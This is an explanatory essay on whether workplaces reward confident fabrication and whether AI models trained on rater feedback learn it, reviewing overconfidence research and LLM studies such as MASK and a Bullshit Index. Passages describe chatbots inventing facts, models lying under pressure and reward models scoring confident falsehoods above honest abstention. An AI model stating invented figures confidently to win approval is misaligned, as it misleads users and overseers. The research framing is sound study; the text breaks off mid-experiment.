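# Do organizations reward confident fabrication, and will AI trained on their feedback learn it?

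## What counts as confident fabrication, and how feedback trains a model

Confident fabrication means stating something as fact, with no sign of doubt, without an adequate basis for it. People do it at work, and so do large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Organizational researchers have long asked whether sounding more certain than is justified helps people win jobs and promotions. The question now also matters for AI, because companies train their models partly on human judgments of the models' answers, and many of the people who give those judgments do so as part of a job. If workplaces favor unfounded confidence, models could learn it from this feedback.

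Suppose a manager preparing for a board meeting asks an analyst what share of the company's Portuguese customers renewed their contracts last year. Nobody at the company has collected the figure. The analyst can invent one and answer "82%." She can hedge, which means signaling doubt in her answer, as in "Perhaps around 80%, going by Spain, but I'm not sure." Or she can abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know." The manager then asks an AI assistant the same question. It doesn't have the figure either and can respond in the same ways.

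Chatbots do invent things in this position. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by one of them, Adam Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates. OpenAI calls this hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement from a language model. Fabrication differs slightly because a fabricated answer can be true. If the Portuguese renewal rate turns out to be 82%, the analyst still made it up.

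### Four ways to say "82%"

The sentence sounds the same whatever is going on in the analyst's head, and at least four different things might be.

She may believe what she says because she half-remembers a slide and mistakes the memory for knowledge, which is sincere overconfidence. Overconfidence in general is confidence beyond what ability or evidence warrants, whether or not the speaker believes it. Or she may be bluffing, which means knowingly presenting herself as surer or better informed than she is. In that case, she has a hunch somewhere near 80 and states it as if she had looked it up.

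She may also not care whether the number is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, argued that the essence of bullshit is this indifference to how things really are. The analyst needs a number that will let the meeting move on, and 75% or 90% would have done as well. Finally, she may be lying. In that case she has seen the true figure, 61%, and says 82% to hide it. Frankfurt points out that a liar has to think she knows the truth in order to steer people away from it. So the analyst in the original case, who has no idea what the renewal rate is, can't strictly lie about it, though she can lie about having checked.

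Frankfurt places bullshit nearer to bluffing than to lying, since both are fake more than false. A counterfeit may be a perfect copy, but it is still fake because of how it was made. But a bluffer, unlike a bullshitter, may care a great deal whether her hunch is right, and may check it later. Frankfurt also attributes bullshit more to circumstances than to bad character. People produce it whenever they have to speak about things they don't know enough about, and an analyst whose job is to have an answer is presumably in that position several times a week.

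Researchers dispute whether any of this vocabulary fits AI assistants, because it is unclear what a model believes or intends. Some therefore define belief through behavior. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when a statement it makes under pressure contradicts its answer to a neutral question. They ask the neutral question three times, and if the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief rather than that it lied. A chatbot that gave three titles for one dissertation would presumably be recorded as having no belief about the title, which fits Frankfurt's point rather well.

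Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure the indifference itself. For each of many statements, they record *p*, the model's internal probability that the statement is true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts it and 0 if the model denies it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. If the model's assertions follow *p*, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. A systematic liar would have *r* near −1, and so also an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on *p*. An index near 1 means the model's claims are almost uncorrelated with *p*. In one of their test conditions, which closely resembles the Portuguese case, a shopping assistant is asked about a product feature whose value nobody has supplied. The index needs many statements to work, so it can't be used to judge a single invented figure, and *p* is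 a proxy, taken from the probabilities the model gives to multiple-choice answers.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and does not require a mind. It allows for "bullshit without bullshitter," which covers any process that earns rewards for convincing assertions, whatever their accuracy. This stretches Frankfurt's concept somewhat. Frankfurt held that the one indispensable mark of the bullshitter is that he misrepresents what he is up to, and it is hard to say what a process is up to, let alone whether it misrepresents that.

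The speaker's state of mind matters little for tracing what feedback rewards, because the manager hears "82%" and can't see what it is based on. "Confident fabrication" describes the statement and its missing basis, so it applies to both the analyst and the assistant. State of mind matters more for choosing remedies. A sincerely overconfident analyst might improve if someone showed her how often she had been wrong, but a bluffer already knows she is guessing and will stop when guessing is no longer rewarded.

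### Three forms of overconfidence, and calibration

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that psychologists were using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got only three. Overplacement is an unwarranted belief that one is better than other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class scored higher. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When people answer questions such as how long the Nile is by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, their ranges contain it less than half the time.

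Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) gave 160 people an easy ten-question quiz and a hard one. On the easy quiz people averaged 6.96 and guessed they had scored 5.86. On the hard one they averaged 3.61 and guessed 4.60, so they overestimated themselves only where they did badly. But they overplaced themselves against the other participants on the easy quiz, by 0.30 points, and underplaced themselves on the hard one, by 0.12. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so they adjust both guesses toward what they expected beforehand, and adjust the guess about others more.

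An invented renewal rate, if the analyst believes it, is mostly a case of overprecision, because a bare "82%" gives no range. If a study finds that overconfident people get ahead but measured overplacement, its result is about people who think they are better than their colleagues, and they aren't necessarily the ones who make up numbers.

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Here are ten yes-or-no business forecasts from two imaginary forecasters, who predicted the same outcomes and differ only in their stated confidence.

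| Forecast | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | No |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | No |
| 7 | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| 8 | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| 9 | 60% | 90% | No |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | Yes |

Ana was right on four of the five forecasts she gave 80%, and on three of the five she gave 60%, so she is calibrated. Ben was also right seven times in ten, but he said 90% every time, so his overconfidence is 90 minus 70, or 20 percentage points. Ben sounds like the better forecaster to anyone who hears the forecasts but never sees the outcomes in the last column. Formulas called proper scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score for stating their true probabilities, but people in meetings do not usually score forecasts this way. Ten forecasts are too few to judge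 a real person by, since someone whose 80% is exactly right will get exactly four out of five only about 41% of the time.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did the same subtraction for eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the models estimated a person's age at death and the chance that the estimate was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average estimate of that chance was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy tests, most models were underconfident. Asking for confidence question by question mixes overestimation with overprecision, a problem Moore and Healy found in most studies of overestimation in people. Michael and colleagues note that researchers have yet to separate the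 three forms of overconfidence in language models. The models also gave their confidence as a number because the researchers asked for one, whereas the manager with the Portuguese question won't ask and will have to judge by tone.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly human raters would score an answer. Developers now use RLHF alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). No program can check a figure that nobody has collected, so training on questions like the manager's depends more on human judgment.

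*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one form of the procedure, which starts once the model has learned to imitate some answers written by people.

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, say "82% renewed" and "I don't have that figure."
2. A rater picks the better one. Records of such choices are preference data.
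3. The developers train the reward model on the preference data, until it gives higher scores to the kinds of answers raters picked.
4. They adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but each pair records little. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, which doesn't make it correct. If a rater compares "82%" with "74%" and both are invented, one is still recorded as the better answer. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but in an early and influential example the developers reduced this to a win or loss before training, so a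 rater who could hardly decide left the same record as one who had no doubt.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model gives the two answers the scores rA and rB, and exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the parentheses. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Lambert cautions that the formula is only a modeling choice.

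A reward model learns from raters' choices and has no separate measure of truth. Suppose raters choose "82%" over "I don't have that figure" three times out of four. A reward model that fits those choices scores the invented figure about 1.1 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 3. Whether the figure is real can affect the score only if raters check it, so much depends on the verification rate, the share of answers whose truth someone checks before or after rewarding them.

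Optimization can then exaggerate the raters' preference. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of giving the invented figure that maximize reward minus penalty are exp((rA − rB)/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β at 1, the odds are 3 to 1, the same as among the raters. At 0.5 they become 9 to 1, and at 0.1 they are about 59,000 to 1. These are calculated examples, not measurements, and real training runs may not reach this optimum. Still, a model could come to give the invented figure nearly every time even though raters chose it only three-quarters of the time.

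### The links in the argument

Workplaces can teach AI models to fabricate only if four things are true. Observers must favor confident speakers, even when their confidence has no basis. Organizations must reward that confidence with status, jobs and promotions. Workplace raters (people who judge AI output as part of their job, either as hired raters or as employees using the tool) must favor it when they rate. And training on those ratings must teach the model to sound confident even when it has no basis for confidence.

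Each of these can fail separately. Observers might turn against the confident speaker as soon as they learn she was wrong. A company might keep records like the table above, and promote Ana. Raters might judge a chatbot by different standards from a colleague, especially when they have instructions to follow. Ouyang and colleagues say that the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the people giving the orders all shaped their labelers' preferences, and Lambert lists the influence of raters' workplaces on the data as an open question. Training may also faithfully pass on the opposite habit, hedging. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately. They suspected this was partly because they had told their labelers to reward epistemic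 humility.

Raters are observers too, and might prefer confident answers even if no organization had ever promoted anyone for bluffing. So a model's confident fabrication is not, on its own, evidence that the model learned this from workplaces. Researchers would also have to show that people from workplaces that reward bluffing label answers differently from people who work elsewhere.

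## How people judge confident speakers before and after the facts come out

A manager who hears an analyst say "82%" can't see whether she looked the figure up, but can hear how confidently she says it. Her tone is some evidence, because people tend to state a number more firmly when they have checked it. Psychologists call judging people this way the confidence heuristic, which Lohre (2020) describes as taking confidence for a signal of competence.

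Judging speakers by their confidence can be a sound shortcut. Suppose half the analysts in a company have checked their figures. Of those who checked, 90% sound confident, and of those who didn't, 30% do. A confident-sounding analyst has then checked with a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and a hesitant one with a probability of 12.5%, so a manager has good reason to believe the confident ones. But if the analysts who haven't checked learn to sound as sure as the rest, the 75% drops to 50%, the same as for an analyst picked at random. The manager can't detect this change in the meeting unless someone compares the figures with the records.

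### Status and sales for the overconfident

Overconfident people gain social status, meaning respect and influence, while their real ability stays hidden. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies testing this. In the first three, people who wrongly believed they were better than others gained higher status in their groups.

These three studies covered both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. Some were experiments, so the explanation can't simply be that outgoing people are both popular and overconfident. But the studies looked at overplacement, which means overrating yourself relative to others, so those who gained status weren't necessarily people who make up numbers.

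To find out how overconfident people made this impression, Anderson and colleagues used a lens analysis, which tests whether overconfident people do a given behavior more and whether observers take it as a sign of ability. A behavior that meets both conditions can convey the impression, and they found a recognizable pattern of such behavior. According to *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), overconfident people in groups speak first, dominate the conversation, talk with authority and show little deference. They may also take up a lot of space. People can do all of this without saying anything false, or anything that a colleague could later look up.

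Advisors who sell their advice have a more direct reason to sound sure. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), overconfidence helped advisors find buyers, both when several advisors competed for customers and when each advisor faced a single customer. But competition made the advisors more overconfident, even when some were better than others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a short account of Moore's work, describes a market in which customers had to guess people's weights and could buy help from advisors. Customers saw in advance how confident each advisor was but not which weight the advisor had picked, so confidence was nearly all they had to go on. The more confident advisors sold more from the start, and over the rounds the advisors gave more and more precise answers. This escalation stopped when customers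 could only take or leave a single advisor. In later rounds customers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

That last detail is a little worrying, because it suggests that a bad record doesn't always drive customers away, even when they know about it. But these customers were still buying answers they hadn't seen. A cleaner test is to show people exactly how an overconfident person performed and then ask what they think of that person.

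### After the scores come out

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (*When overconfidence is revealed to others*, 2013) ran that test in three studies. In some they measured how overconfident people were in ordinary group work, and in others they manipulated overconfidence through tone of voice and posture. At first, confident people got higher status, as in the earlier experiments. Even after the other participants received clear, objective information about everyone's actual performance, the overconfident had no lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

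Other experiments, however, had found clear penalties for overconfidence. Tenney and colleagues recount that eyewitnesses who were confident and wrong about one memory became less believable about their other memories, and that people passed over job applicants who turned out to have exaggerated a crucial skill. If there were generally no such penalty, someone who overrates herself would come out ahead when nobody checked and no worse than her accurate colleague when somebody did.

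Tenney and colleagues noticed that the eyewitnesses had expressed their confidence in words, while the group members in the studies by Kennedy and colleagues had mostly shown it through voice and bearing. To test whether this difference explained the conflicting results, Tenney and colleagues ran six main experiments and a replication. The first, Experiment 1A, had 444 online participants.

Each participant first did a practice round, guessing the emotion in each of ten photographs of faces. Participants then chose one of two male candidates as a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would determine the participant's chance of winning a $50 drawing. Both candidates had supposedly done the same practice round. Half the participants read what the candidates thought of their own performance. The confident candidate wrote that he had done excellently and better than the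 vast majority, and the cautious one wrote that he had probably scored below average.

The other half saw videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates talked about where they came from and how many siblings they had. Neither candidate mentioned the test. The confident man spread his arms over the chairs beside him, looked up at the interviewer and spoke in a confident voice. The cautious man leaned forward with his hands in front of him, looked down and spoke softly. Participants rated both candidates from 1 to 6 and chose one. After learning that both had scored below average, they rated the candidates and chose again.

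Before the scores came out, confident words and a confident manner worked equally well. Readers rated the confident candidate 4.39 and the cautious one 3.19, and viewers gave them 4.12 and 3.07. These differences are fairly large, at 0.90 and 0.75 standard deviations. Afterwards the readers preferred the cautious candidate, by 3.19 to 2.80. The viewers still preferred the confident man with his arms over the chairs, by 2.82 to 2.45, though he had done just as badly.

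The same thing happened in a repeat with a harder task (guessing ages), in Experiment 1B with female candidates, and in Experiment 2, where one group of students read statements and the rest met the candidates in person. The table gives the share of participants who chose the confident candidate.

| Experiment | Participants | Words, before scores | Words, after | Manner, before scores | Manner, after |
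|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: men | 444 | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Repeat with ages | 201 | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| 1B: women | 311 | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| 2: meeting in person | 256 | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

The written claims came across as slightly more confident than the body language, which might have made the people making them lose more standing once the facts came out. Tenney and colleagues reran their analyses to account for this difference, and the results held or became stronger.

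The ratings only partly support reading the table as a punishment for boasting in words. In Experiment 1A, the confident man's final rating was almost the same whether he had boasted (2.80) or only looked sure of himself (2.82). The cautious man's rating differed more. It stayed at 3.19 if he had written that he probably did badly, but fell from 3.07 to 2.45 if he had only looked timid. He accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the verbal and nonverbal channels. Among the female candidates, the cautious one accounts for more than four-fifths, and Tenney and colleagues found no significant difference between channels in how far the confident one's rating fell. In Experiment 2, the confident candidate accounts for the larger part of the gap. So when the facts come out, observers appear both to mark down the person whose claim was wrong and to spare the one who had warned them.

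Sparing the cautious candidate isn't quite a reward for calibration either. In Experiment 2, participants learned that both candidates had scored average. The cautious candidate had again written that he was probably below average, so he was wrong too, but he had underestimated himself, and his rating rose from 3.81 to 4.13. Perhaps people like a pleasant surprise. If so, an advisor who expects to be checked could gain by always promising a bit less than she can deliver, which would also misstate what she knows.

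### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues explain the difference between words and manner by plausible deniability, meaning that a speaker can later deny having claimed anything and still seem believable. Someone who says "I did better than the vast majority" has made a claim that a score can refute. Speaking loudly doesn't commit the speaker to a particular level of confidence, or even to being confident about this task, because it may just be how that person talks. Manner is also harder than words to report to someone who wasn't there.

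A rival explanation is that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive it when the confidence turns out to be unjustified. Three further experiments offer evidence on which explanation is right.

In Experiment 3, with 462 people, both candidates responded to their poor scores by saying that they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how credible this was and how much they trusted the man who said it. On a six-point scale, the confident candidate scored 3.63 if he had only looked confident and 2.33 if he had written that he was, a difference of more than one standard deviation. So people find the denial easier to believe when no written statement contradicts it. This doesn't yet show that they forgive him because he can deny having been confident, though, since participants might believe a man because they like him.

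Experiment 4 separated the two explanations better. All 536 participants included in the analysis watched the same two performances, each showing a man answering questions on a tablet for about 20 seconds. One man nodded and tapped fluidly, while the other moved his head from side to side and hesitated. Half the participants were told that the men were taking the emotion test, and half that they were rating products online. Then everyone learned that both men had done badly on the emotion test. If people simply forgave an attractive manner, it shouldn't have mattered which task they were told the men were doing.

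Among observers who thought they had watched the products task, the share choosing the confident man fell from 77% to 63%, so he kept his lead. Among those who thought they had watched the test itself, it fell from 83% to 47%, roughly an even split. A confident manner therefore doesn't protect a speaker once observers can connect it to a result. This is the strongest evidence in the series because the nodding was identical in both groups.

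The last experiment, Experiment 5, is closer to office life and less tidy. In it, 302 students played managers and assessed two employees whose job was to give them dependable information. In clips of about five seconds, each employee announced two decisions, such as adding a product line. One sounded sure of both decisions and the other sure of only one. Some participants also read how confident each man said he was, some saw only the clips, and some saw the clips without sound. Each employee then turned out to have been right about one decision and disastrously wrong about the other.

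Before the facts came out, between 71% and 83% of participants in each group thought the confident employee was better at the job. Afterwards, that fell to 42% of those who had read the note, 45% of those who had heard him and 56% of those who had watched without sound. None of these three figures differs reliably from half. A clearer difference appeared when participants chose whom to believe about another decision. Among those with the note, 68% believed the cautious employee, compared with 62% of those with sound and 43% of those without.

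But the participants without sound also thought the confident man was somewhat less sure of his decisions. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for this, the silent group still differed significantly from the group with sound, but no longer from the group with the note. They point out that being less clearly confident about a specific decision is part of what makes confidence deniable. That is fair, but it means Experiment 5 can't cleanly separate deniability from a weaker impression of confidence.

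Experiment 5 also extends the finding to overprecision, a second kind of overconfidence that is much closer to the invented renewal rate. The employee was too sure that his decisions were right, whereas the boastful candidate in the earlier experiments claimed to be better than other people. Observers reacted to both in much the same way, and Tenney and colleagues doubt that ordinary people ever distinguish the two.

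All these participants judged strangers, and the experimenters told them the truth within minutes, without their having to look for it. Coworkers with a shared history might be better at reading a speaker's manner, since they know how she sounds when she has really checked. Tenney and colleagues suggest this, and expect strangers, job applicants and consultants to benefit most from a confident manner. But coworkers may never learn the truth. In the Portuguese case nobody collected the figure, so the meeting, and even the year, could end without anyone being shown the truth as the participants were.

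### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the world

In the comparisons so far, people usually prefer a confident person to a hesitant one before the facts are known. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that the claim that people dislike uncertainty, and that advisers should therefore hide it, is wrong, or at least far too broad.

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result. In all but two of the studies, they made their own forecast and rated the advice. As in earlier research, advisors who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones. But participants did not rate advisors lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or saying that one result was "more likely" than another. In the other two studies, participants chose between two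 advisors and were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

"There's a 70% chance the home team wins" and "I'm not sure, but I think the home team wins" have different effects, although both admit that the home team may lose. The first sounds like someone who knows how uncertain the game is, while the second is about the advisor and could come from someone who doesn't follow the sport. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* points out one odd exception, which is that people disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added a "probably." A vague word like that may convey doubt without telling the listener how much there is.

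People can like an advisor without following the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 later studies, with 17,615 participants, of what people did when accuracy earned them money. Ten of the studies were about basketball, baseball or football games. Participants first typed in their own prediction, then saw one from a statistical model or, in a couple of studies, a human advisor. For a football game, some read only that the model's best prediction was 45 total points. Others read the same prediction and that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

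In most of the studies participants then chose which prediction to submit, their own or the advisor's. In two, Gaertig and Simmons measured how far people moved, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (model's prediction − initial prediction)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees the model's estimate of 50 and changes their answer to 45 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who ignores the model's estimate scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1.

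In 11 of the 12 studies, people tended to follow the advice more when it came with the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This did not depend on the interval's width, the quality of the advice, or whether people could see how well the advisor had done before. Gaertig and Simmons had two reasons to expect such a result. The first is that an advisor who pretends to know exactly what will happen isn't very credible to people who know that sports are unpredictable. The second, which doesn't depend on people valuing honesty, is that an interval lets people test their own guess. Someone who predicted 75 points and reads "between 30 and 60" may well give up on 75.

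These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Radzevick and Moore, whose customers favored confident sellers. The results differ partly because of what people could see. In the weight-guessing market, the answers were hidden, so customers had to judge advisors by their confidence. In the sports studies, people saw the estimate itself, and adding an interval left the best guess unchanged. Competition between advisors can't fully explain the difference, because people also preferred uncertain advice when Gaertig and Simmons made them choose between two advisors.

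The subject of the advice probably matters more. Nobody can know the score of tonight's game in advance, so certainty about it looks foolish. A person's weight is already a fact, so an advisor who is unsure of it may just be bad at judging weights. Lohre similarly distinguishes uncertainty due to one's own lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance or other outside causes, and suggests that whether a person can admit doubt without losing credibility may depend on which it is.

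Observers also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, roughly those who stop to question their first reaction, regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappears when the situation is highly certain.

Last year's Portuguese renewal rate looks like that sort of situation. The year is over, so a manager could reasonably think that a competent analyst would have the figure. Even a reflective manager might therefore hold the analyst's doubt against her, even though she is unsure because the company never collected the data. The analyst could help herself by saying, "We don't track renewals by country. Spain was at 80%, so I'd put Portugal between 70% and 90%." This explains that her doubt comes from missing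 records, and it gives the manager a range to work with. None of these experiments tested that wording, but it combines the features that people tolerated and leaves out the one they marked down.

The same features are easy to fake. Gaertig and Simmons took their intervals from past data, betting odds and published forecasts, so the 75% was based on evidence. An analyst who also has never seen the Spanish figure could still say "between 70% and 90%" and sound both competent and candid. That range would be as much of a fabrication as the 82%, but harder to catch, because a wide range will often contain the true figure by luck.

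### What this predicts for written answers

Written answers have no posture or tone of voice, so applying these findings to written answers at work, and to an AI assistant's answers in particular, is an inference. Experiment 1A gives it some direct support, because the "words" in that experiment were a written statement that participants read on a screen. However, those participants believed they were choosing a human partner. Experiments with people who rate AI text are needed to find out whether they react the same way.

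Text leaves a record, so a writer can't easily claim afterwards to have meant something else. Once somebody checks a false "82%", its author should lose credibility, and a colleague who wrote "I'd put it between 70% and 90%" should be judged more favorably. An organization that checked every written claim should therefore give people a reason to state their doubts.

Still, the candidate in Experiment 1A explicitly wrote that he was confident. "82% renewed" doesn't mention confidence, though it can still be refuted. The closest evidence comes from Experiment 5, where one group heard a firm "We will add Product line A" with no note about the speaker's confidence. Those participants lowered their opinion of the speaker about as much as the group with the note did. But they had heard his voice, so we can only guess how readers treat a flat false statement with neither a voice nor an explicit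 claim of confidence.

The manner of a text can also suggest mastery of a subject. A crisp summary with headings and technical vocabulary can do this without containing a single sentence that a record could refute. Tenney and colleagues note that words can be deniable too, as when a driver hints at a bribe without offering one. A writer could defend "Portuguese renewals held up well last year" against nearly any figure the company later found. If checking is strict but catches only specific claims, some writers will presumably become vague rather than honest, and people who judge them by their proven errors would not notice. A writer with a proven error can also attack the proof, for instance by calling the database out of date.

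The less hopeful half concerns the time before anyone checks, because then the confident statement has the advantage. How much checking would cancel it? Suppose raters chose between two written answers exactly as the readers in Experiment 1A chose between two candidates, with 68% favoring the confident one when they don't know the facts and 40% when they do. If someone checks a share *v* of the answers before the raters choose, the confident answer wins

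68 − 28*v* percent of the time.

With no checking, that figure is 68%, and with half the answers checked it is still 54%. It falls to 50% only when about 64% of answers are checked. The calculation also assumes that the confident answer is always wrong, as the confident candidate was. Real confident answers are often right, and each one that passes a check would presumably lead people to favor the confident style more.

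The training data for a reward model built on such choices would include only which answer won. If the data didn't show which answers had been checked, and people checked half of them, the Bradley–Terry formula would score the confident falsehood about 0.16 points above the cautious answer. If people checked every answer, the falsehood would score about 0.41 points below. The percentages behind these figures come from people choosing a partner for a game about faces, so they can't give the real threshold for any workplace. They illustrate how raters who turn against a confident falsehood whenever they discover one could still, on the whole, train a model to produce it.

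## Whether overconfidence and bluffing pay in hiring and promotion

Even if a manager believes the analyst's "82%", employers deciding whether to hire or promote her can also use interviews, perhaps tests, and often years of results to find out what she really knows. The people who gave confident strangers higher status in laboratory groups had much less information.

Nobody seems to have published the ideal study, which would record which employees invent figures, which admit to not knowing, and which are later promoted. Overconfidence is easier to measure because it can be tested with a quiz, so most of the evidence is about people who overrate what they know or can do. Some of it comes from real applicants and real jobs, and some from students role-playing.

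### A day at an assessment center

In *Playing the trump card*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019) came closest to a real hiring decision. They studied 76 people who had applied for a leadership position and spent a day at a large HR consultancy in the Netherlands. Each candidate did a role-play, one or two interviews, a personality questionnaire and a test of cognitive ability. One of 12 consultants then scored each candidate on competencies the consultant had picked from a database of 104.

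The candidates ended the day by answering 24 general-knowledge questions, such as how many days a hen needs to incubate an egg. Each question had three possible answers, and candidates stated how sure they were of their choice, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. The consultants never saw the results. Candidates scored as more overconfident if they were surer of their answers than their number of right answers would predict, so the score measures overprecision.

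The more overconfident candidates got higher scores for "leading and deciding." Ronay and colleagues give the correlation as 0.35 in their text but 0.27 in their table, so overconfidence accounts for either 12% or 7% of the variation in those scores. Overconfident candidates also scored higher for "adapting and coping" but lower for "organizing and executing," and overconfidence was barely related to the average score across all competencies (a correlation of 0.05). Ronay and colleagues say that overconfidence predicted hiring recommendations, which is a generous description, because their data are competency scores and they don't report who got the job.

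The consultants also rated how overconfident each candidate had seemed, and their ratings were unrelated to the quiz results. The quiz showed 58 candidates to be overconfident, and the consultants identified 23 of them (40%). They also thought 10 of the 18 underconfident candidates (56%) were overconfident. They gave lower competency scores to the candidates they suspected of overconfidence, but apparently they suspected the wrong ones. The consultants may have been better judges than this suggests, because their questionnaire asked whether a candidate overestimated his job performance, and someone can be realistic about that and still be far too sure of his quiz answers.

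Ronay and colleagues then looked for what overconfident people do differently. They had 140 students act as candidates for an imaginary leadership job and give a five-minute talk to two trained research assistants, who rated them. The overconfident students got somewhat better marks for nonverbal delivery, especially eye contact, gestures and use of space, but not reliably better marks overall or for verbal qualities such as structure and persuasiveness. Tenney and colleagues found that nonverbal confidence is the kind speakers can most easily deny later.

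The overconfident candidates probably weren't bluffing. In a separate test with 127 students, Ronay and colleagues paid half of them to match their stated confidence to their actual performance, and those students were about as overconfident as the rest. Bluffers would presumably have stated less confidence to earn the money. Ronay and colleagues think overconfidence works because it is sincere, so people don't show the small signs of deceit that can expose a bluffer. But they didn't show the consultants any deliberate bluffers, so nobody knows whether one would have done as well.

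### From school tests to top jobs

Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Top Jobs*, looked at where overconfident people end up after decades of work. They used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows about 17,000 people born in the UK in a single week, and focused on 3,602 of them who worked full time at age 42. These people had taken 18 tests of cognitive ability as children and teenagers, and had also told researchers how clever they thought they were and how good they were at school. Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure ranked everyone on both measures and counted people as overconfident if they placed themselves higher than their test results predicted.

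About a fifth of the group had what the study calls a top job, such as chief executive, senior police officer, lawyer or doctor. The chance of having one was 3.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of overconfidence (roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its top sixth). Among people with similar test scores, family backgrounds, education and home lives, the difference was 1.4 points. This smaller figure may understate the effect of overconfidence, because overconfident teenagers might get into better universities partly by aiming for them. Actual ability mattered more than three times as much as overconfidence in both comparisons.

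The advantage was greatest for the most overconfident fifth, who were 5 percentage points more likely to have a top job than the least overconfident fifth. It appeared mainly among university graduates, for whom each standard deviation of overconfidence went with a 3.2-point higher chance of having a top job. For everyone else the difference was less than one point, which could easily be chance.

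The study looked at real jobs, so it is closer to actual careers than a day of role-play, but it can't show how people got those jobs. Employers may have mistaken confidence for skill, or overconfident people may have applied more often. Shure and Adamecz (2023), in *Overconfidence dictates who gets ‘top jobs’*, suggest that overconfident people put themselves forward for promotion more often and sooner. Some of the people counted as overconfident may also have judged their abilities correctly, because school tests miss some abilities.

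Overconfidence may help people less in jobs where their work is easier to check. It explained 12% of the gap between men and women in top jobs in law, economics and management, but none of the gap in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Shure and Adamecz think this may be because the scientific jobs are more technical. The difference would make sense if engineers' mistakes come to light sooner than management consultants' do. But the result is about the gap between men and women, so it doesn't establish that overconfidence helps engineers less.

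### Putting the volunteers in charge

If overconfident people are more likely to volunteer for management, it matters how well volunteers manage. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, tested this at the University of Essex with 555 people, most of them graduate students. Everyone first rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 randomly chosen sessions, the experimenters gave the role to those who wanted it most, and in 19 others they drew lots. There were 96 volunteer managers and 90 lottery managers. Managers and workers earned the same on average.

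Each manager led four different teams in turn. A team had a manager and two workers, who solved numerical, spatial and verbal problems, and its score was its result on the type it did worst. The manager could see the score but not which type it came from, so she had to keep asking her teammates how they were doing and move people between problem types.

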